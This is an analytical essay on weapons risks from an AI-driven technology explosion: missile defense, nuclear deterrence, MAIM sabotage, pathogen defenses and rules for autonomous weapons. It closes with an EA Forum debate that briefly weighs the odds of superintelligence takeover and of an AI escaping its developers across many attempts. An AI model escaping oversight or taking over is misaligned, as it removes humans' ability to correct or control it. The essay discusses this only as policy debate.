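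More production alone would not make such a shield work. Garfinkel and Dafoe think missile defense probably favors the attacker at every scale. If each interceptor has a 90 percent chance of hitting, about ten missiles get through when each side launches 100, and about 100 get through when each side launches 1,000. They were modeling attacks on ships, but the same problem applies to cities. The scenario in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* requires much better interceptors, and an industrial explosion that multiplied both sides' missiles would make defense harder.

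AI might instead help a state find its rival's nuclear weapons before they were launched. In a "splendid first strike", the state would then destroy the entire arsenal, including submarines and missiles on trucks. Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace described such a strike in an interview with 80,000 Hours, but she and her colleague Sam Winter-Levy think AI probably won't make one possible. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that as long as nuclear deterrence survives, AI's military and economic benefits need not let one state completely dominate another. If AI did undermine deterrence, the leading state could coerce its rivals almost without limit.

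*Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of the interview, lists some ways AI could help an attacker, such as combining data from many sensors to track submarines and finding patterns in the movements of mobile launchers from satellite images. But light and radar don't travel far through seawater, so searchers depend heavily on sound. The ocean is vast and noisy, and modern missile submarines are very quiet. On land, a defender can use decoys and tunnels or move its launchers more often.

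AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* takes the opposing view, but describes a successful attack as nearly impossible today. The attacker would have to prevent the victim from launching on warning, track every submarine and mobile launcher in real time, and destroy them all within minutes. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that a large technological lead could make success possible, but not certain enough to justify the risk.

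That second judgment is hard to dispute. If a rival has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying all ten is only about 60 percent, if the attempts are independent. One surviving submarine could carry dozens of warheads. A shared weakness could improve the odds, for example if one new sensor revealed every submarine, but the attacker would have to trust a system it had never tested in a nuclear war.

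Horowitz (2026) questions the assumption that uncertainty about AI must make escalation more likely. Leaders who worry that AI systems will make errors might become more careful about using these systems for early warning or strikes. This seems plausible in peacetime, but leaders would have less time to be careful in a crisis.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani have the better argument about whether a disarming attack would be worth the risk. But even a government that only fears such an attack may keep more missiles ready to fire or let more officers launch them, and either choice makes an accident more likely. The danger is greater if the attacker's improvement is in software, because a better program for analyzing existing sensor data could arrive in months, while a new class of submarine takes more than a decade to design and build. If finding submarines requires new sensors across whole oceans,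 the attacker will be slow too.

### Shifts in power and the threat of sabotage

The other route to great-power war in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* is a change in which country is strongest. The political scientist Graham Allison calls this danger "Thucydides' Trap", after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Athens's rise and the fear it caused in Sparta. Allison's book *Destined for War* (2017) lists sixteen cases from the past five hundred years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. Twelve ended in war, including Britain and Germany in 1914 and the United States and Japan in 1941. The peaceful cases include the Cold War and the United States' overtaking of Britain.

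Historians and political scientists have criticized both the name and the list. Donald Kagan, a historian of ancient Greece, had argued long before that Athens was not growing stronger in the years before the war and that the war was avoidable. Joseph Nye pointed out that in 1914 Germany also feared a rising Russia, which complicates an account based only on Britain and Germany. Japan was much weaker than the United States in 1941 and attacked after an American embargo cut off its oil. Sixteen cases is also a small sample, and the total depends on which rivalries Allison counted. Neither of the cases since 1945 led to war, so twelve out of sixteen is a poor estimate of the danger between nuclear powers.

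These objections don't apply to the simpler idea that a state may prefer to fight now if it expects to be much weaker later. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, because the rising state can't reliably promise not to exploit its future strength. The rising state can offer concessions along the way if power shifts slowly, but no concession may be large enough if power shifts enormously in a year or two. Japan's attack fits this idea better than Allison's, because Japan's oil reserves were running down.

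MacAskill and Moorhouse mention the danger that a leading power would attack a rival that was catching up, and they add in a footnote that China might use force if the United States were pulling away. An intelligence explosion could produce either situation. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear program in the early 1960s and decided against it. Israel and the United States did bomb Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

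In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to attack the AI projects themselves. They argue that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival whether the rival controlled it or lost control of it. Each state would therefore sabotage any rival project that seemed about to succeed, and the expectation of sabotage would discourage everyone from trying to build superintelligence. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

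The attacks could start with spying and covert damage to training runs, then progress to open cyberattacks and finally to missile strikes on data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues think large data centers are too exposed to protect. Building one underground would take three to five times as long, and insiders or hackers could still damage it. To keep the threats from escalating, they recommend that states explain in advance what would provoke each response, build data centers away from cities and allow inspections.

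Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubt that the threat would deter anyone. A state would lose its project whether it gave it up or refused and suffered sabotage, so it may as well keep going. They also warn that poor intelligence could lead a state to attack too early. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Jason Ross Arnold argues that rivals can't easily see how far an AI project has advanced, and that sudden progress could catch them off guard.

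Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They add that sabotage threats are useful even against a determined state, because such a state would have to spend money on protection and might choose less risky methods. Another critic, David Abecassis, worries that AI could go from automating its own research to superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections this takes months or years, which would leave time to intervene.

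Their reply to Rehman and colleagues only partly succeeds. Making a project slower and more expensive is worthwhile, but a government might still start one. The proposed limit is also hard to apply. Hendrycks and colleagues would treat fully autonomous AI research as a reason for sabotage, but no sharp point separates AI that assists researchers from AI that replaces them. Two governments could disagree in good faith about whether a project had crossed the line, and one of them might then bomb a data center.

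Two of the same critics, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, have also written for RAND, an American policy research organization, about how to reduce the temptation to attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI industry more resilient, drawing on measures that stabilized the nuclear rivalry. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint. Both proposals conflict with MAIM, which depends on data centers remaining easy to damage.

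### Blackmail

War between great powers requires at least one powerful government to choose it, but blackmail could give much smaller groups a reason to acquire weapons of mass destruction. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that engineered pathogens would be most useful to people "unhinged enough" to make a believable threat to release them. A threat works only if the victim thinks the blackmailer might carry it out. Somebody who cares about human life, including their own, would have good reason to back down if the victim refused, so their threat is less believable than one from somebody who doesn't care. If blackmail helps groups gain power, these weapons would shift power toward the most callous groups.

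A government might give up a great deal in response to even a doubtful threat, because a one percent chance that a group would kill ten million people amounts to 100,000 expected deaths.

But recklessness alone isn't enough for blackmail to work. The group has to prove that it has the weapon without helping the police find it. It also has to convince the victim that payment will end the threat, which is harder the more unhinged it seems. A government that pays invites further demands. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that failed to make a biological weapon, did make sarin, a nerve agent. It released the sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people, and did not use it to bargain for anything.

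Nuclear weapons also seem to have been of little use for blackmail. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found in *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017) that states with nuclear weapons were no better than others at forcing opponents to make concessions. MacAskill and Moorhouse could answer that their argument predicts this result, because those governments wanted to survive, which made their threats hard to believe.

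*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* goes too far in claiming that a group that values many lives "cannot credibly threaten to destroy them". Britain, France and the United States all threaten nuclear retaliation that could lead to their own destruction, and their rivals take the threat seriously. These threats are more credible because they are meant to answer an attack, not to extract money or territory. The paper also suggests that AI could let people make irrevocable commitments, including to retaliate at great cost to themselves. Cautious governments could use the same technology to make their threats believable, or to commit never to give in to blackmail. That would reduce the advantage of being reckless, although a mistaken commitment could be catastrophic.

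### The yearly risk

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a technology explosion to significantly raise the yearly risk of a global catastrophe "for many years". They don't say what the risk is now, how much it would rise or how many years they mean. If the yearly risk stayed at 0.1 percent, the chance of a catastrophe over a decade would be about 1 percent. If it rose to 1 percent and stayed there, the chance would be nearly 10 percent.

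"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" also doesn't estimate how far other changes would offset the increase. Its section on abundance says that rising incomes seem to make war less likely and lead societies to spend more on safety, and an intelligence explosion could make people much richer. But a new weapon could be ready before most people had become richer.

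## The proposed responses and their critics

Preparing for these weapons now makes sense only if waiting would be worse. The argument for waiting is that an aligned superintelligence could work out how to deal with pathogens and drones better than anyone can today, while a badly misaligned one would take over before anybody could deal with them. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for some problems. For example, searching for new drugs by hand has limited value if AI will soon search much faster.

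"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" argues for working on a challenge now if it will arrive before a superintelligence that can help with it, or if the chance to act will close before then. Treaties take years to negotiate, and early rules can last for decades. People also bargain differently once they know who has won. For example, the United States and China might each promise today to respect the other's sovereignty if it gets superintelligence first, but the winner would have little reason to make that promise afterward.

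MacAskill and Moorhouse count highly destructive technologies among the challenges that could arrive before helpful superintelligence. They expect nanotechnology to come late, so they see limited value in preparing for it now, but they would still like a few people to become experts in it.

The test gives different results for different weapons. Engineered pathogens pass easily because AI models already help with much of the planning. Drones also pass because governments are negotiating rules for autonomous weapons now. A thousandfold larger nuclear arsenal would need an industrial explosion, and superintelligent advice might well be available by then, so the case for acting early depends mostly on how long arms treaties take. Mirror bacteria could be an early problem because they probably don't depend on atomically precise manufacturing, so it would be safer to treat them like other pathogens.

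*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* has no detailed argument that weapons will arrive early. Its chapter on what to do has sections on digital minds and space governance, but none on weapons. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they don't mean to imply that other actions are unimportant, and they note that bioweapons already get more attention than most of the challenges they discuss. That is a reasonable reason to say little about pathogens, but it doesn't apply to nuclear arsenals or missile defense. The proposals relevant to weapons are scattered through the rest of the paper, usually in a sentence or two.

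### Protection against pathogens

The most concrete of these proposals address pandemics. MacAskill and Moorhouse want to install far-UVC light indoors, stockpile advanced protective equipment and build systems to identify and track new pathogens.

Hospitals have long used ultraviolet light to kill germs, but conventional ultraviolet can harm skin and eyes. Columbia University Irving Medical Center explains that staff can therefore use it only in empty rooms, and that people bring in new germs when they enter. Far-UVC has a shorter wavelength, 222 nanometers instead of 254, and barely penetrates living cells. *Managing infectious aerosols to counter engineered pandemics* describes how this allows filtered krypton-chloride lamps to shine through a whole room while people are in it. The light inactivates a wide variety of pathogens, so nobody has to identify a new one before using it.

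Laboratory tests show that far-UVC quickly inactivates airborne germs. Showing that it prevents many infections is harder, because people also catch diseases in places without lamps. *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care* reports a randomized trial of germicidal ultraviolet light, not specifically far-UVC, in the common spaces of homes for older adults. The researchers recorded 596 infections over 211,952 bed-days. They found no significant difference within any single cycle of the study. When they modeled all the cycles together, the lamps reduced infections by 0.319 a week, or 12.2 percent.

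A reduction of that size would help in an ordinary winter but would not stop a pandemic. If each infected person infects three others, transmission has to fall by two-thirds before an outbreak starts to shrink. Lamps in every shared indoor space would presumably reduce transmission more than lamps in a few common rooms, but nobody has tested that.

Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues (2026), in *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections*, describe a trial of far-UVC itself in 12 Danish care homes with 635 residents. The trial was not randomized. One home had lamps in common rooms, and another had them in residents' rooms as well. With only one home in each lamp group, the trial can't separate the effect of the lamps from other differences between the homes. Kristensen and colleagues intended it partly to help judge whether a randomized trial would be worthwhile.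 One of the listed affiliations is UV Medico, which makes the lamps.

The economic case depends on the same missing evidence. In *Cost-benefit analysis of far-UVC lamps for reducing indoor infection transmission*, Matysik, Christian and colleagues (2026) modeled lamps in Switzerland and Germany and found them highly cost-effective in both normal winters and pandemics, but they say the result needs real-world validation. Safety looks better established. *Far UVC A potential adjunct to current approaches for room air disinfection*, a presentation on the US Food and Drug Administration's website, cites extensive evidence that far-UVC is safe for skin and eyes within current exposure limits and reports no significant effect on air quality in real rooms.

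Governments have started to fund research on cleaner air. The US is spending $150 million on new technology for it, according to SEJ's *Buildings May Soon Have 'Immune Systems' That Fight Airborne Disease* (2026). That is less than fifty cents per American, which is reasonable for a research budget but far less than it would cost to equip the country's buildings with the technology.

Protective equipment needs less new science. A good respirator filters out particles whatever pathogen they carry. But hospitals and other users need enough respirators before an outbreak starts, and according to a 2024 Blueprint Biosecurity report quoted by Longterm Wiki, manufacturers could not make enough high-quality ones for future pandemics. Blueprint Biosecurity, a nonprofit, favors stockpiles and reusable respirators. A nurse who uses one disposable respirator per shift needs more than 200 a year, while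 a single reusable one with spare filters could last for much of that time. Protective equipment is probably the most dependable of the three measures, at least for keeping hospitals, power stations and food supplies running.

Monitoring would give people more time to put on the respirators. Laboratories can sequence the genetic material in wastewater and look for anything spreading fast, including pathogens no doctor has seen. If infections double every three days, finding an outbreak three weeks earlier means finding it at less than a hundredth of the size. The benefit would be greatest for a disease that spreads for a long time before anyone feels ill.

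AI might speed up some of this work. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *AI Tools for Existential Security*, another Forethought publication, argue that speeding up a protective application even slightly could be crucial if the application then arrives before the danger. They suggest collecting the data such tools will need, removing obstacles to their adoption, and persuading whoever controls computing power to devote it to these tools early. One of their examples is a contact-tracing app that gives users tailored advice about exposure to disease. They also point out that one group can often speed up a useful tool by itself, whereas delaying a dangerous capability may require everyone to agree.

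This argument is good for software but much weaker for lamps and respirators, which depend on factories, building work and public trust, all of which take time. The best reason to start early is that defenses, unlike weapons, have to be widely used before they do much good. Even if a superintelligence designed a perfect lamp, electricians would still need time to install it.

### Rules for autonomous weapons

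MacAskill and Moorhouse use autonomous weapons as an example of a window of opportunity that could close early. Countries are setting norms for these weapons now, and those norms could affect how many drones they build later.

In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (August 2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross called for negotiations on a new protocol. The committee defines autonomous weapons as ones that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention, and warns that they are already spreading. The opportunity was a November conference on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member countries that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. An expert group had spent three years preparing for the conference and adopted a report by consensus on 4 September. At a United Nations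 preparatory meeting, diplomats praised the group for agreeing on elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the instrument would be binding.

The conference left that open too. On 21 November the member states agreed to start drafting an international instrument over the next two years, according to the conference's chair, Julien Thöni, in The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026).

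The convention works by consensus, so any country can block an agreement. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Brazil and six other countries had proposed starting negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the final agreement a "significant achievement", while Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained that states had agreed only to talk for a fourteenth year.

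If technology advanced ten times faster than now, two years of drafting would be equivalent to twenty at today's pace. The countries that build the most advanced weapons also have the most to lose from a ban. Other countries could go ahead without them, as they did with anti-personnel landmines in 1997 after talks under the same convention failed to produce a ban. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, although it made the weapons less acceptable. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the Baltic states decided to leave it because they feared Russia. Norms can last, as MacAskill and Moorhouse hope, but this one weakened when several members felt threatened, and a technology explosion would make many countries feel threatened at once.

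### Verification and surveillance

Countries are more likely to accept limits on weapons if they can check that their rivals are complying. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that all major countries would probably prefer a world without biological weapons, but that an agreement to ban them is very hard to verify. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union joined it while secretly running a huge biological weapons program. Talks on adding inspections collapsed in 2001.

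AI could help by going through more satellite images, shipping records and laboratory data than human inspectors could. MacAskill and Moorhouse also mention surveillance that preserves privacy. For example, a program might check a company's DNA orders against a list of dangerous sequences and tell inspectors only about matches, so the company would not have to reveal its other work. Countries could go further and build AI-controlled forces that verifiably can't break a treaty, or have a jointly trusted AI enforce it. These are still proposals, and each side would have to be sure the other had not tampered with the system. Such an agreement could also be hard to escape if both sides came to regret it.

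"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" concedes that better surveillance would help catch terrorists and people plotting coups, but would also help authoritarian governments find dissidents. The trade-off is worse for finding terrorists than for checking compliance with treaties, because terrorists are so rare. Suppose ten people in a country of 100 million are planning a biological attack, and a system correctly classifies 99.9 percent of everyone it watches. It will probably catch all ten, but it will also flag about 100,000 innocent people. A government that respects the law would have to investigate them carefully, while a dictator could just arrest them. Inspecting a limited number of laboratories and DNA suppliers would require far less surveillance of ordinary people.

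### Access to AI advice

MacAskill and Moorhouse want as many people as possible to have superintelligent advice, but without access to dangerous knowledge such as how to design a biological weapon. Wide access to advice would make it harder for a small group to gain too much power and help governments react faster. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he expects governments to adopt AI advice more slowly than companies, because of procurement rules and concerns about data privacy. The paper recommends revising those rules and training public servants now.

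Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests and use separate filters to block others. These measures work only while the developer controls the model. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention publishing model weights as one way to fully decentralize access, but anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards. Dangerous knowledge is also hard to separate from useful knowledge. Vaccine researchers, for example, need to understand what makes a virus harmful. Developers could give vetted researchers more access than the public, which would be safer, but developers would then decide who counts as a legitimate scientist.

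### Slowing the intelligence explosion

More time would help with all of these problems. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he expects progress to be too fast and recommends slowing the intelligence explosion. He thinks economic growth of about 10 percent a year would be a good pace. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* offers three ways to slow progress down.

The leading power, such as the United States and its allies, could build a lead large enough to let it proceed with some caution. The countries behind it might agree to let it keep that lead if it promised to share power and wealth with them. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a guaranteed 80 percent of an enormous pie is much better than an 80 percent chance of all of it. The average payoff is the same, so the argument holds for a country that dislikes risk, but one that put its chances of winning at 95 percent might still prefer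 to race. The promise would also have to be credible, and building the lead could itself provoke a rival to attack.

Governments could also require developers to test models for alignment and dangerous capabilities before release. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this would probably need international agreement, since otherwise it could benefit countries without such rules. A rule that applied only at release might also fail to slow the most important part of the intelligence explosion, because a company could use an unreleased model to do its own AI research.

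The third proposal is to start the intelligence explosion earlier so that it happens more slowly. Suppose AI software can become 1,000 times more efficient before it reaches a limit. If developers achieve a hundredfold improvement gradually, only a tenfold improvement remains by the time AI can take over the research. The feedback loop would then end sooner, and further progress would require more chips. But nobody knows where the limit is, or how capable AI must be for the loop to start. An earlier start would also leave less time to install lamps and negotiate treaties, which is a serious drawback if the weapons are the main concern.

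### The case for a moratorium

Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, objected to much of this on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, in comments under the post announcing *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. He thinks superintelligence would very probably take over, that nobody has shown alignment to be possible even in principle, and that this problem therefore overrides all the others. He wanted an enforced global moratorium and pointed out that the paper never mentions one. He called the idea of an earlier start "terrible and reckless" because nobody knows when AI will begin to improve itself.

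Moorhouse replied that a problem that could ruin everything else doesn't necessarily deserve all the effort. A car crash on the way to a wedding would undo all the other preparations, he said, but couples don't spend their whole budget on car safety. Colbourn answered that car crashes are unlikely. He compared superintelligence to one of the couple being about to join a mission to Mars that half the engineers on the guest list expect to be fatal.

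Moorhouse also tried to show that the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Suppose one person puts the chance of takeover at 60 percent and another at 1 percent. The first will value work on preventing takeover 60 times as much as the second does. Other work matters only if there is no takeover, which the first thinks is 40 percent likely and the second 99 percent, so the first will still value that work about 0.4 times as much as the second does. Colbourn put the chance of takeover at about 90 percent, which lowers the 0.4 to about 0.1.

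This calculation understates the disagreement, because anyone dividing a fixed budget has to compare the two kinds of work. Relative to other work, Colbourn would value preventing takeover about 900 times as highly as somebody who thought the risk was 1 percent (90 divided by 0.1). Moorhouse accepts that the paper's other challenges matter less to anyone nearly certain of takeover. But he thinks humanity will more likely than not avoid it, so they mainly disagree about that probability.

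Another commenter, Sharmake, disputed Colbourn's claim that alignment would have to be reliable to "13 9s", or about one failure in ten trillion. Sharmake thought an AI would get perhaps hundreds or thousands of real chances to escape, and that one or two nines (90 or 99 percent) might be enough. But an AI with a thousand chances and 99 percent reliability would fail about ten times, so that level would be enough only if developers usually caught the early attempts and learned how to stop later ones, which Sharmake expects and Colbourn doubts.

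Moorhouse conceded more on pausing. He agreed that an earlier start would be reckless if it accidentally hastened a software-driven explosion or made it more likely, and he suggested measuring how much AI speeds up AI research and having developers report it. He also wrote that "perhaps we should have emphasised more that pausing is an option". Colbourn had also objected to "if-then" commitments, which are promises to act once a warning sign appears, because an AI might have escaped by then. Moorhouse replied that most of the commitments he had in mind were not about takeover, and that a blanket moratorium might be no easier to carry out.

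Colbourn also argued that stopping superintelligence would make work on the other problems redundant. Moorhouse answered, "Makes sense", but he conceded too much about weapons. A moratorium on superintelligence would leave today's models in use, which already help people plan work in biology. Countries would also keep building drones and missile defenses. A pause would give them more time to build up protection and agree on rules, but they would still have to do both.
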